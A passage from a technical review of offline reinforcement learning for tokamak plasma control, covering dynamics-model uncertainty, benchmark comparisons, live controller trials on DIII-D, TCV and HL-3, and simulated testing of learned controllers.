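With g = 1.1, the error is 0.06 after five steps and 11.6 after 50. With g = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1. A model can therefore be useful over long periods if the machine damps small differences. But an unstable quantity, such as the vertical position of a tall plasma, soon becomes unpredictable.

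Char and colleagues note that MOPO, a well-known method, ran its model for only one or five steps at a time. Their own DIII-D model was often accurate for a whole discharge, which they considered unusual. In rare cases its errors still exploded, so they kept the predicted state, and its change at each step, between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the data. These limits keep the policy from training on absurd plasma states, but predictions within them can still be wrong.

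An *ensemble* gives some warning of such errors. Engineers train several models on the same task, often giving each a different random sample of the records. Their predictions tend to agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little. Each model can also predict the random variation that more data would not remove, such as sensor noise.

Suppose five models predict beta_N, the normalised plasma pressure, after each of two possible commands. For a familiar command they predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and for an unfamiliar one 1.4, 1.8, 2.1, 2.5 and 2.7. The unfamiliar command has the higher average, 2.1 against 2.0, but its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.06 for the familiar one.

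MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimisation, subtracts a penalty for this uncertainty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u is a measure of the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is the predicted beta_N and u is the standard deviation, a policy with λ = 0.2 still chooses the unfamiliar command. With λ = 0.3 it chooses the familiar one. The records do not show which choice is right.

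Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error, because models trained on similar data can all make the same mistake. Char and colleagues found that their ensemble was overconfident. A well-calibrated model's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time, and the same holds for other percentages. For beta_N, the stated and actual percentages differed by an average of 26 points, where 0 is perfect and 50 is the worst possible. They attribute part of the gap to testing on the most recent discharges, which differed from earlier ones. A new controller would face the same difficulty, since it always runs on discharges later than those in its training data.

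### Setting the strength of the penalty

Each of these methods has at least one setting that determines how far the policy may depart from the records. Char and colleagues object that engineers have to tune the penalty by testing the controller on the real device. Offline training is meant to avoid those tests, which were impractical on DIII-D.

They therefore used no penalty and relied on a form of domain randomisation, training the policy in many versions of the dynamics model. To choose between policies, they built a second set of models, also trained on the discharges held back from the first set. In these models, policies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) did better than those trained with SAC, another common algorithm. The comparison is useful, but the held-back discharges were only 10% of the data, so the two sets of models probably share many errors.

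Sonker and colleagues also left out the penalty. They argue that when the models disagree, the simulated plasma spreads over many states, so the policy gets less training in uncertain regions. This does not make the policy cautious in the way MOPO's penalty does, because a policy that maximises its average return can still choose an uncertain command if a few models predict a very good result.

An engineer could instead try to estimate each policy's return directly from the records. One approach gives more weight to recorded discharges that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight is a product over all the steps, so small differences at each step multiply. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the operators to take each recorded action in a 180-step discharge, the weight is 1.1¹⁸⁰, or about 28 million. A few discharges can then dominate the estimate. Levine and colleagues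 conclude that such estimates work best when the policy stays close to recorded behaviour.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) replies to the objection most directly. It agrees that existing methods rely on trials for tuning, often without documenting them, and proposes TOReL, a procedure that uses only the records. TOReL first fits an ensemble of dynamics models and adjusts it until the error of the average prediction is small and roughly matches the disagreement between the models. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the ensemble is overconfident. TOReL then trains policies with different settings, runs them in the ensemble and picks the settings with the highest median return.

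Fellows and colleagues tested TOReL on IQL, MOPO and two other methods. In 18 of 28 tuning tasks, the predicted performance had a strong, statistically significant correlation with the true return. On four tasks, a tuning method with access to the real environment needed between 5,000 and 36,000 trial steps to match TOReL. If a DIII-D discharge provides 180 steps, that is 28 to 200 discharges.

These results weaken the claim that tuning requires the machine, but they do not settle the question for tokamaks. Ten of the 28 tasks showed no such correlation, and all the tests used simulated benchmarks. The theory also concerns the model's error on the states and actions that the new policy will produce, whereas TOReL measures error on recorded data. It relies on disagreement to reveal problems outside that data, but the DIII-D ensemble of Char and colleagues was overconfident even on recorded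 discharges.

Other proposals rely more on live trials. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, ranks policies by the critic's average value at the end of training and then runs the top few in the real environment. This reduces the number of trials, but the ranking relies on the same kind of estimate that distribution shift inflates. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) averages the return over several simulators and proves that this improves selection in a simple problem with two actions. However, the algorithms it selects continue learning after deployment, which a tokamak operator may not allow.

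### The RL4F benchmark

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods on the same plasma-control tasks. In its benchmark, RL4F, a policy controls one of four *profiles*, which describe how rotation, density, electron temperature or pressure varies from the centre of the plasma to its edge. The policy sets the power and torque of the neutral beams, the gas valve and the total power of a microwave heating system. Its inputs are the present profile, the present target and the target 200 ms ahead.

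Nobody can test dozens of policies on DIII-D, so a learned model takes the machine's place. Bao and colleagues trained an ensemble of 25 neural networks on about 18,000 real discharges. They started this *reference model* from real plasma states, replayed the operators' commands, and recorded the plasma states it predicted. This produced 5,882 artificial discharges with almost 946,000 steps of 20 ms. The policies learn from 5,282 of these discharges, and the rest are for tuning and testing.

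Each test covers 300 discharges with ten random seeds each. The target profile changes and later changes back. The table gives the average root-mean-square error across the profile, so lower is better. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Rotation | Density | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Imitation* | | | | |
| GCIL | 17.76 | 0.860 | 0.323 | 8,775 |
| *No dynamics model* | | | | |
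| TD3+BC | 13.13 | 0.836 | 0.301 | 7,629 |
| CQL | 13.58 | 0.865 | 0.362 | 6,162 |
| IQL | 16.23 | 0.831 | 0.302 | 7,526 |
| EDAC | 13.30 | 1.037 | 0.507 | 6,017 |
| MCQ | 15.10 | 0.828 | 0.244 | 7,174 |
| *With a dynamics model* | | | | |
| PPO | 9.36 | 0.733 | 0.240 | 6,333 |
| COMBO | 8.09 | 0.691 | 0.264 | 6,096 |
| MOPO | 8.66 | 0.727 | 0.193 | 5,199 |
| MOBILE | 26.86 | 1.184 | 0.408 | 6,855 |
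| RAMBO | 8.03 | 1.583 | 0.655 | 5,358 |
| BAMCTS | 24.38 | 1.023 | 0.534 | 9,412 |

On every task, the best method used a dynamics model. The advantage was largest for rotation, where the best method without a model had an error 64% higher than RAMBO's. RAMBO trains its policy against deliberately unfavourable versions of its model. Bao and colleagues attribute the rotation result to the need for sustained correction after each change of target, because methods tied to recorded behaviour cannot depart from it far enough. The gap was smaller for density, which they take as a sign that the records cover that task well.

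Some model-based methods did poorly. RAMBO was the worst of all the methods on density and temperature, and BAMCTS, which combines a model with tree search, was worse than imitation on all four tasks. Imitation did better than offline reinforcement learning in 13 of the table's 44 comparisons, so Bao and colleagues' claim that offline reinforcement learning had substantially lower errors across all tasks is true of the best methods but not of every method.

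MOPO was the most consistent method and had lower errors than PPO on all four tasks. Its uncertainty penalty may have helped, since PPO trained in the same kind of model without one, but the two methods also use different learning algorithms. The evidence is mixed, because PPO came first and MOPO second to last in a simulated comparison for rotation control by Sonker and colleagues.

The tuned settings support the concern of Char and colleagues. The best value of λ for MOPO was 0.5 for rotation, 1 for temperature and pressure, and 5 for density. For TD3+BC, α ranged from 0.15 to 5, so an engineer could not simply copy a setting from one task to another. Bao and colleagues chose the settings by their reward on validation discharges, apparently by running the policies in the reference model. Since that model stands in for the machine, the benchmark allows trials that an engineer with only records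 could not run.

Testing in a learned model also favours methods that learn a model themselves, because their models have the same design as the reference model and learn from data it produced. The simulated plasma is also much easier to predict than the real one. Bao and colleagues measure accuracy by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. For the main component of the rotation profile, the reference model scores 0.45 on real DIII-D data, while the models trained on its artificial data score 0.91. For density, the figures are 0.46 and 0.85.

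The artificial plasma is also smoother because Bao and colleagues average random samples from 25 networks at each step of the dataset, which reduces independent noise to a fifth. The small statistical errors they report measure variation between simulated runs, and would be just as small if the reference model represented DIII-D inaccurately. They acknowledge that the ranking of the methods may not hold for other tokamaks.

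RL4F does not test safety either. Its reward includes only the tracking error, with no penalty for approaching a limit, and its data cover only the steady phase of each discharge, without outliers. A policy could score well with commands that would cause a disruption on the real machine.

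## Controllers trained on recorded discharges

In each of the five studies described here, researchers on DIII-D, TCV or the Chinese tokamak HL-3 fitted a dynamics model to past discharges, trained a policy inside the model and ran the policy on the machine. The live tests were short, so problems in individual discharges are often more informative than the average errors.

### Beam power and rotation on DIII-D

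Char and colleagues used DIII-D's eight neutral beams to control both beta_N (the normalised plasma pressure) and *differential rotation* (the difference in rotation speed between where the safety factor q equals 1 and where it equals 2). Physicists suspect that a larger difference makes the plasma more stable. Because two of the beams can point against the plasma's rotation, operators can vary the total power and torque separately.

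The records covered 15,534 discharges, divided into 268,702 steps of 100 ms. When predicting one step ahead, the model explained only 46% of the variance in beta_N and 33% on average over all its outputs. Char and colleagues nevertheless found that it often captured the trend of a whole discharge.

Before trying the policy, the researchers tested the model by itself. They used it to search for the constant power and torque that would bring beta_N to 1.75 and the differential rotation to 40 thousand radians per second. The best combination, 3.6 MW and 2.1 newton-metres, brought beta_N very close to its target in discharge 191614. The differential rotation was higher than in the reference discharge but fell short of its target. The model had predicted this shortfall, because more torque would have raised beta_N too far. This was the most successful of their three tests, but the model only had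 to find two constant settings. Feedback control also requires it to predict how the plasma responds to each correction.

In discharge 191611, the policy adjusted the beam power while the torque stayed at 2 Nm. Beta_N followed its rising targets at first, slightly overshot the last one and began to oscillate. The plasma then disrupted. Char and colleagues later found a bug in their setup that, at high beam usage, changed the power by more than the policy had requested. The bug took effect 4.5 s into the discharge. It may explain the oscillation, since a feedback loop that overcorrects can oscillate even if the policy is sound.

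They then ran the policy in the dynamics model, which did not contain the bug. In the simulated discharges where beta_N reached its target of 2.5, it did not overshoot or oscillate. This supports the bug as an explanation, but only weakly, because the policy had trained in the same kind of model. In many other discharges, beta_N never reached the target, and the policy kept raising the power. This is a problem whatever caused the oscillation. The reward counted only the distance from the targets and included no penalty for approaching an instability, so the policy had learned to respond to an unreachable target by heating the plasma further.

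Timing may also have contributed. The policy made one decision every 100 ms in training, but on DIII-D it sent a request roughly every 10 ms, so it could make about ten corrections during one model time step.

Rotation control was worse. In discharge 191616, the power stayed at 5 MW and the policy adjusted the torque to follow a series of falling targets for differential rotation. At 4 s it reduced the torque, and the rotation dropped to its target but kept falling, and the policy soon raised the torque again. Char and colleagues suspect that the policy avoided large changes in torque because these also affect beta_N. It had learned to track both quantities together, and beta_N was easier to control.

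Char and colleagues did not have time to run DIII-D's existing beta_N controllers in the same conditions, but they expect that these controllers would have tracked the target more reliably.

### Avoiding tearing instabilities

A policy can be trained specifically to avoid instabilities only if the training includes some measure of the danger. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes another DIII-D controller whose reward includes such a measure.

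The magnetic field lines in a tokamak lie on nested surfaces. On a surface where q = 2, each line closes on itself after two trips around the ring. Because the plasma has some electrical resistance, field lines there can break and reconnect, forming separate loops called *magnetic islands*. If the islands grow, the plasma has a *tearing instability* and loses energy.

Tearing is especially dangerous in the conditions planned for ITER, where q near the edge is about 3 and the plasma rotates slowly. The q = 2 surface is then close to the wall, and the islands can lock to it and cause a disruption, often before a controller can shrink them. Seo and colleagues therefore wanted to prevent the islands from forming.

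They used signals from magnetic sensors to label each moment in the records as stable or unstable. A neural network then learned to predict, from the plasma's profiles and the next commands, how likely a tearing instability was 25 ms later. Its output, the *tearability* T, is between 0 and 1. The network also predicts beta_N, and the reward combines the two:

R = beta_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

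where k is a threshold chosen by the designer. Suppose k = 0.5 and the plasma has a beta_N of 2.2 and a tearability of 0.45. The reward is 2.2. If more beam power raises beta_N to 2.3 and the tearability to 0.55, the reward falls to −0.05. The policy therefore has a strong reason to stay below the threshold. But it gains nothing from a wider margin, since a tearability of 0.1 earns no more than 0.49 at the same beta_N.

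The policy sets the total beam power and the triangularity of the top of the plasma, and conventional controllers calculate the individual beam powers and coil currents. Each training step started from profiles drawn at random from the records and simulated the next 25 ms. This kept prediction errors from accumulating over a long simulated discharge, but the policy was not trained on the effects of its commands beyond 25 ms.

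Seo and colleagues describe these live discharges:

| Discharge | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193273 | Conventional, beta_N target 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193266 | Conventional, beta_N target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193277 | Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Learned, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the steady phase |
| 193281 | Learned, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end of the steady phase |
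| 193282 | Learned, with added radio-frequency heating | Disruption after a fault in plasma current control |

The most cautious of the three thresholds, k = 0.2, led to a disruption. The operators had set a minimum beam power to keep the plasma in H-mode, but the training had not included this limit, and the policy often reduced the power to it. Later analysis showed that the network could predict the instability 300 ms before the disruption. The policy requested less power, but the beams were already at the minimum. If the training had included the limit, the policy might have learned to avoid plasmas that it could escape only by reducing the power further.

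In discharge 193282, the conventional control of the plasma current failed at 3.1 s. The tearability rose above the threshold and the policy brought it back down, but the plasma later disrupted because its current was too low. Seo and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign of robustness, though one accidental disturbance is limited evidence for that.

All but one of the discharges earlier in the session disrupted, compared with only two once the learned controller was in use. This is encouraging but not a fair comparison of the controllers, because the pressure targets differed and tearing began in some of the earlier discharges before the learned controller was due to start. The conventional controller also avoided tearing when its target was only 1.7, although discharge 193280 had a higher time-integrated beta_N. The plasma's survival in 193280 is better evidence than its low reported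 tearability, which is not independent because it comes from the network used to train the policy.

### Planning the shutdown

Engineers can also use records to plan a discharge in advance, with no learned policy running during it. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the *rampdown*, the phase at the end of a discharge when the plasma current falls. Ending a discharge early is one way to prevent a damaging disruption, but the rampdown can also cause one. In a high-performance campaign at JET, most disruptions occurred in this phase, and raising the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 MA increased the disruption rate of one scenario from about 20% to 50%.

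Density is one reason for the difficulty. Tokamaks tend to become unstable when the *Greenwald fraction* approaches 1:

f = nπa²/I

where n is the average electron density in units of 10²⁰ per cubic metre, a is the plasma's minor radius in metres and I is its current in megaamperes. If f is 0.8 at 140 kA, reducing the current to 112 kA before the density or the radius has changed raises it to 1. A fast shutdown can therefore push the plasma over the limit, while a slow one leaves more current and energy in it for longer.

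The training set contained only 311 rampdowns. Just five rampdowns in the database came from the high-pressure, high-density plasmas of interest, and all five were incomplete. To make up for the lack of data, Wang and colleagues built physics into the model. Its main equation describes the stored energy W:

dW/dt = heating − radiation − W/τ

The *confinement time*, τ, determines how quickly the plasma loses heat. The model calculates it from a standard type of formula, with coefficients fitted to TCV's records. A neural network then multiplies the result by a correction between 0.75 and 1.25. This range limits the network to changing the formula's estimate by at most a quarter in an unfamiliar plasma, where an unrestricted network could be wrong by any amount.

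The model simulates about 10,000 rampdowns a second on one graphics processor. The policy trained on many simulations at once, with different starting plasmas and disturbances, to lower the current to 40 kA and the stored energy to 500 joules. Wang and colleagues (2025) list the penalties in a preprint of the same study. Each step before the goal subtracted 5 points, plus amounts that rose with the current and energy. Breaking a soft limit, such as a Greenwald fraction of 0.8, subtracted 1,000 points, and breaking a hard limit, such as a fraction of 1, subtracted 50,000. The penalties for breaking limits applied only when the chance of a violation exceeded 5%, because a plan that avoided every limit in every simulation would probably be too slow.

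The result was a schedule for the current, beam power, elongation and minor radius. The researchers programmed it into TCV's control system by hand, and conventional controllers followed it. Wang and colleagues consider such a schedule easier to apply on safety-critical machines than a policy that acts in real time.

The standard rampdown disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ. The first optimised one reached the goal before disrupting. However, an old software fault had made the plasma's position and shape inaccurate, and the team took two more discharges to fix it. In the next discharge, 81751, the plasma moved vertically and disrupted. The plan would have been stable if followed exactly, but a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall increased the growth rate of the vertical instability about tenfold.

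After a real plasma disrupted, Wang and colleagues added random errors in this gap to the training. This is domain randomisation with a parameter they had not previously thought to vary. The new plans shrank the plasma less, which kept it closer to the outer wall, where currents induced in the metal help to hold it in place. In discharge 82875, a similar error had almost no effect, even though the plasma was taller and would normally have been less stable.

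Wang and colleagues retrained the model and the plan several times during the experiment, in less than ten hours each time. The last five of the nine discharges ended at low current and energy. For the final two, they raised the initial current from 140 to 170 kA and recorded their predictions beforehand, so they could not adjust the model to fit the result. Discharge 82878 largely stayed within the predicted range. Discharge 82877 departed further from it, because a beam failed and the plasma already had a tearing instability when the rampdown began. Both still ended below 40 kA.

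The 170 kA test required a small extrapolation. The archive had no rampdowns from plasmas with the test's combination of current, pressure and density, but it apparently contained many low-pressure discharges at higher currents. Even for ordinary rampdowns, the worst 5% of predictions could have large errors.

A statistical test compared the optimised discharges with earlier high-pressure ones, using the current and energy at the end of the plasma. According to the preprint, the probability that an equally large difference would arise by chance was 0.25% for the energy and 2.4% for the current. Including the two debugging discharges raised the figure for the current to 12%. Wang and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small and TCV's condition, including the state of its walls, changes over time. The optimised discharges also came after the standard ones, so the test cannot separate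 the effect of the new plans from that of changes in the machine.

Five successes in a row are also weak evidence about rare failures. A controller that failed 45% of the time would succeed five times in a row in 5% of cases. A team would need 299 discharges without a disruption to show with 95% confidence that the disruption rate is below 1%, the level Lehnen proposed for ITER. It would also have to leave the controller unchanged throughout, whereas the TCV team kept improving its plans.

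Reinforcement learning may not have been essential here. The optimised schedules were fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues think a human expert with the same fast model might have found similar ones.

### Magnetic control without a physics simulator

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, trained a magnetic controller in a model learned entirely from discharges that PID controllers had run. They wanted to be able to train a new policy between discharges, which on ITER may be as little as 30 minutes apart. Training a policy in the learned model took 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

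Such a model has to stay accurate over many more steps than the models for beam control. Simulating 400 ms of plasma in 1 ms steps takes 400 consecutive predictions, while the model of Char and colleagues, which uses 100 ms steps, needs only 40 for a four-second discharge. A model trained only on recorded states never learns to predict accurately from its own slightly wrong outputs.

Wu and colleagues addressed this with *scheduled sampling*, in which the model sometimes receives the recorded state during training and sometimes its own previous prediction, so it learns to make reasonable predictions from imperfect inputs. Together with an ensemble and two other techniques, scheduled sampling reduced the average error for every predicted quantity by at least 58.8% compared with a standard recurrent network.

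The model was unreliable outside the range of its training data. After training on discharges at 300 to 600 kA, it predicted the current of a 700 kA discharge with an error of 152.6 kA. Adding two or four discharges at 700 kA to the training data reduced the average error by about 90%, and adding six worked almost as well as adding all 67 available. The lack of data affected predictions of the plasma's shape much less. These results support raising the current in small steps and retraining after each one. But somebody still has to control the first few discharges at each new current, when the model is least accurate.

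For the live test, the policy learned to reproduce the plasma current and shape recorded over 500 ms of an earlier 300 kA discharge. In the model, its error was 2.55 kA in the current and 0.34 cm in the minor radius. On HL-3, it sent voltage commands to 17 coils every millisecond for 400 ms. In discharge 12781, the elongation rose from 1.30 to 1.46 within 100 ms and then fell to 1.38. Wu and colleagues report that the current and boundary followed their targets accurately, and that the policy could also follow a new target for triangularity without retraining.

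Recorded discharges can therefore be enough for magnetic control, at least over a short period and for a plasma similar to one that operators have already made. They do not solve the problem of new shapes, which was one reason Degrave and colleagues chose a simulator instead of TCV's archive.

### Controlling the whole rotation profile

Sonker and colleagues aimed to control the plasma's rotation speed at every radius on DIII-D, where Char and colleagues had found rotation difficult to control. They used the gas valve and microwave heating as well as the beams. Gas slows the plasma from the outside because the new particles arrive with little momentum. Microwave heating tends to lower the density, which speeds up the rotation, usually starting partway between the centre and the edge.

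They trained 25 models on about 18,000 discharges, using steps of 20 ms. They also chose the targets more carefully, taking the target profiles for each simulated discharge from another discharge in the same experimental session. The machine had already produced those profiles under similar conditions, so the policy was less likely to learn from targets it could not reach.

To choose an algorithm, they compared 13 methods in simulation. PPO, which trained inside the 25 models, had the lowest error, at 29.5. EDAC and MOBILE followed with 32.1 and 33.0, while CQL had an error of 80.8. Plain imitation had an error of 36.5, better than nine of the other twelve methods.

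The comparison favours PPO because PPO was tested in the same models it trained in. It trained in one model at a time, whereas the test averaged all 25 at each step, but an error shared by all the models would affect both. CQL learned directly from the records, without these models. The test also covered only three reference discharges from a single session. Sonker and colleagues chose these because their experiment would use the same setup, but the ranking may not hold for other plasmas. In the RL4F benchmark, CQL's error for rotation was only about 45% higher than PPO's.

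The PPO policy took control of discharge 203022 at 1.5 s and quickly adjusted the torque to bring the rotation towards its target. When the target fell at 3 s, the policy reduced the torque slightly and opened the gas valve sharply, and the rotation dropped. At 4.5 s the target changed to a profile close to the existing one, and the policy mostly stopped adjusting the beams. The rotation near the centre then jumped for no clear reason. Sonker and colleagues found no clear evidence of tearing or large collapses of the core. At about 5.2 s the rotation moved back towards the target without any action by the policy.

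The rotation followed the changes in target but remained offset from it throughout. Torque and gas changed in the expected direction, which suggests that the policy had learned something real about the plasma. One discharge is not enough to determine how much of the drop after 3 s was due to those changes, especially since an equally notable movement happened later without them. Sonker and colleagues doubt that the gas alone could have caused the drop, and suggest that a temporary change in the plasma may have left it in a slower state.

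### Different signals in training and on the machine

Sonker and colleagues attribute much of the difference between simulation and experiment to the measurements. The training data contained profiles from Zipfit, a program that fits smooth curves to the measurements after a discharge. Zipfit does not run in real time, so on the machine the policy received noisier, rapidly varying estimates from a neural network called RTCAKENN. The researchers also tried training a dynamics model on the RTCAKENN estimates, but the noise prevented it from learning well.

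The researchers had expected some mismatch, so they added random noise to the policy's inputs during training, increasing it until performance began to suffer. This teaches the policy not to react to every fluctuation, but because the noise averages zero, it cannot prepare the policy for a consistent difference, such as a live estimate that is always 5 units too high at some radius. The models also lacked the delays of the real actuators, so the effect of each command appeared sooner and more clearly in training than on the real machine.

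Sonker and colleagues suggest giving the training program the smooth profiles while the policy receives only the data that would be available live. Researchers have used this approach for walking robots, where the simulator provides exact terrain data that the robots' sensors do not measure. The better data used in training helps the policy learn to act well on the poorer data it will have live.

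This was less of a problem on HL-3 because its live measurements closely matched the offline ones. Wu and colleagues used a neural network, EFITNN, to reconstruct the plasma's shape in real time, with a relative error below 1% compared with the standard offline program.

Measurement errors also affect predictions of instability. Seo and colleagues varied the measured electron temperature in discharge 193280 by 10%, which changed the tearability by about 10% on average. The same variation in electron density changed it by about 20%. A 20% increase would raise a tearability of 0.45 to 0.54, above the threshold of 0.5, without any change in the plasma. The trend over time remained similar, so the policy could still detect growing danger, but the exact margin from the threshold is unreliable.

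### Faults and gradual changes

In four of the five studies, something outside the policy failed during the experiments. Char and colleagues had the beam bug, Seo and colleagues lost control of the plasma current, and Wang and colleagues had a software fault and a failed beam. Sonker and colleagues had problems with the beams and with the *gyrotrons*, the devices that produce the microwaves, and they regard such problems as common on a machine this complex. If every command takes effect in the dynamics model, the policy isn't trained to continue when an actuator is missing. Designers can add simulated failures to the training, as Sorokin and colleagues did for magnetic sensors.

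The records that Sonker and colleagues used span more than a decade, during which engineers upgraded DIII-D several times, so even when everything works, repeating the commands of an old discharge no longer produces the same plasma. The team's main reference discharge was number 161409, more than 41,000 discharge numbers before the live test.

Suppose that each newton-metre of torque added 10 units of rotation before an upgrade and adds 8 after it. If half of the records come from each period and nothing in the data identifies the period, the model learns an average of 9. To produce a rotation of 40, a policy trained in this model requests about 4.4 Nm, but the upgraded machine reaches only about 36. The rotation stays too low unless feedback corrects the error. An ensemble gives little warning, because its models all learn a value near 9 and therefore agree with one another.

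Using only recent discharges would remove the outdated records, but also many examples of rare plasmas. Sonker and colleagues propose adding a hidden variable to the model that represents the machine's current configuration, or letting the policy adapt during the discharge. On TCV, Wang and colleagues kept their model up to date by retraining it on new discharges during the experiment. But each retraining produces a new plan, and the previous plan's successes are only indirect evidence that the new one is safe.

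## Testing the controller and running the first live trials

Engineers need to test each new version of a policy before it controls a plasma. They can run thousands of tests in simulation, but these reveal only problems that the simulator can reproduce. Live discharges can reveal other problems, though each one risks a disruption. Engineers therefore run the simulated tests first and use the results to decide which live discharges are worth the risk.

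### Unseen discharges and planned targets

The simplest test is to run the policy in models and on discharges that were not used in its training. This can expose a policy that exploits the errors of one model. Char and colleagues used such a test to choose their policy for DIII-D.

When a team picks the policy with the highest score, that score usually overestimates the policy's performance. If the team compares 20 equally good policies and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 1.9 too high on average. To get a fair estimate, the team has to score the chosen policy again on discharges it did not use for training or selection.

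The team should also rehearse with the exact targets planned for the experiment. In a rehearsal, Char and colleagues might have seen that their policy would keep adding beam power when it could not reach a beta_N of 2.5. They could then have lowered the target or capped the power.

Tests on records miss any difference between the recorded signals and the live ones, such as the one that affected Sonker and colleagues' rotation controller. An engineer can partly check for such differences by feeding the policy live readings saved from an earlier discharge and seeing whether its commands are sensible. This does not test whether the policy can control the plasma, because the recorded plasma cannot respond to the commands.

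### The EAST test of 1,024 scenarios

A policy that takes its targets as inputs may handle some targets well and others badly. Adishchev and colleagues tested their EAST controller on 1,024 simulated scenarios, each with a different combination of values for 11 targets, including the plasma's current, density, elongation and minor radius (half its width). They chose the combinations with a Sobol sequence, which spreads a limited number of points more evenly than random sampling. A regular grid with only three values per target would have required 3¹¹, or 177,147, simulations.

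The table shows how many simulated plasmas became diverted and how long they stayed that way. Each episode lasted up to 1.2 s.

| Target current | Scenarios | Formed | Held for 0.1 s | Held for 0.5 s | Held to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 341 | 100% | 98% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 341 | 98% | 95% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 342 | 59% | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 1,024 | 86% | 77% | 67% | 58% |

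Adishchev and colleagues count a scenario as successful if the plasma became diverted, which gives a success rate of 86%. They conclude that the controller can reliably reach targets below 300 kA. It did reliably form the diverted plasma in these scenarios, but about a quarter of them still failed before the end.

A controller can fail this test without a disruption, because the episode also ends if the current is more than 50 kA from its target or an X-point is more than 20 cm from its target. Another controller might still recover a real plasma in that condition. The simulation records why each episode ended, so an engineer can count these cases separately from those in which the plasma collapsed.

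### Setting the permitted operating range

The combination of current and minor radius was by far the best predictor of whether a diverted plasma would form. Adishchev and colleagues found that success was likely if

a > 0.2045 I − 37.83

where a is the target minor radius in centimetres and I is the target current in kiloamperes. At 300 kA the minimum is 23.5 cm, which every target in the test exceeded. It rises to 27.6 cm at 320 kA and 33.7 cm at 350 kA. An engineer could therefore permit 320 kA only for plasmas with a minor radius of at least 28 cm, plus a safety margin.

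This limit probably has a physical cause. A smaller plasma with the same current has a higher current density, and Adishchev and colleagues believe some of these plasmas are impossible on EAST without extra heating. More training would not help in those cases, so the right response is to exclude them.

The permitted range also depends on how long the policy has to keep control. Suppose the operators accept failure in up to 5% of simulated scenarios. None of the three current ranges meets this standard for the whole episode, but both ranges below 300 kA meet it for the first 0.1 s of the diverted phase. The operators could let the policy form the diverted plasma and then hand control back to a conventional controller within 0.1 s. This is only an illustration, since Adishchev and colleagues do not consider the controller accurate enough for real-time use.

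Every test scenario started from the same plasma, reached its targets at 0.6 s and ran once, in the simulator used for training. The results therefore do not show how the policy would perform with a different starting plasma, a faster rise in current or an error in the simulator.

Evenly spread targets may also include few of the most extreme combinations, so it helps to test those deliberately. Sorokin and colleagues tested their DIII-D policy on four extreme shapes in simulation. Its average shape error was 2.0 cm for an ordinary shape not seen in training and 3.5 to 5.2 cm for the extreme ones. The X-point error rose from 1.7 cm to 8.2 cm when the target X-point was as far as possible from the centre of the machine. The power supplies were close to their voltage limits for that target, so the policy had little voltage left for corrections.

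### Delays, noise and faults

The next simulated tests make the equipment perform worse than the engineers expect. To test delays, the engineers can lengthen the time between a measurement and the resulting command in small steps until the policy loses control of the plasma. In TCV's tallest plasma, an uncorrected displacement grows by 15% in 0.1 ms and by 52% in 0.3 ms. If an extra 0.1 ms makes the policy fail in simulation, a power supply slightly slower than its model could cause a failure on the machine.

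Noise tests should include constant offsets as well as random errors, because an offset may have contributed to the large X-point error that Sorokin and colleagues found on DIII-D.

Engineers also need to switch off sensors at different times. Sorokin and colleagues kept the same sensors off throughout each training episode, and on DIII-D an inspection before the discharge determines which sensors the policy will do without. Neither procedure covers a sensor that fails partway through a discharge and suddenly changes the policy's inputs.

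The tests should include the actuator limits that operators will set on the day of the trial, such as a minimum beam power, which was missing when Seo and colleagues trained their policy.

All these tests require engineers to think of the fault in advance. Connecting the simulator to the real control software can reveal other errors, such as a signal with the wrong sign or unit. GSevolve, the second simulator that Sorokin and colleagues used, connects directly to DIII-D's control system. In *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) describe PACMAN, a framework for running learned predictors and controllers on that tokamak. For one predictor, the user can replace the model's output with a chosen test signal and check how the receiving programs respond. A similar test of the beam software might have exposed the beam-command bug that Char and colleagues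 found only after their experiment.

### Computing time

The policy on TCV has only 50 microseconds to compute each command because signal processing and data logging take up the other half of each 100-microsecond cycle. If the computer uses each of the network's 266,280 parameters in one multiplication, it must perform more than five billion multiplications per second. Degrave and colleagues removed the calculations needed only for exploration, compiled the rest into machine code and designed the network to fit in the processor's fast cache memory.

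The controller's slowest calculation matters more than its average one. If one calculation in a million finishes late, a controller running at 10,000 cycles a second misses a deadline about once every 100 seconds of plasma operation. A few test discharges would probably not reveal the problem. Degrave and colleagues therefore ran an automated benchmark on every compiled policy to check that it consistently met the time limit.

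The control computer's calculations also have to be accurate enough, because its processor is a different type from the training hardware's. An engineer can check their accuracy by giving the original and compiled policies the same inputs and comparing their commands.

Controllers for quantities that change more slowly have more time for each calculation. Rothstein and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning controller for beam and microwave heating that needed 0.8 ms per calculation and had to run only once every 50 ms. Another controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, took 15 ms of a 20 ms cycle. A neural network usually performs the same number of operations each time, but an optimiser may need more for some plasmas, so its worst-case calculation time needs a more careful check.

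### Removing the exploration noise

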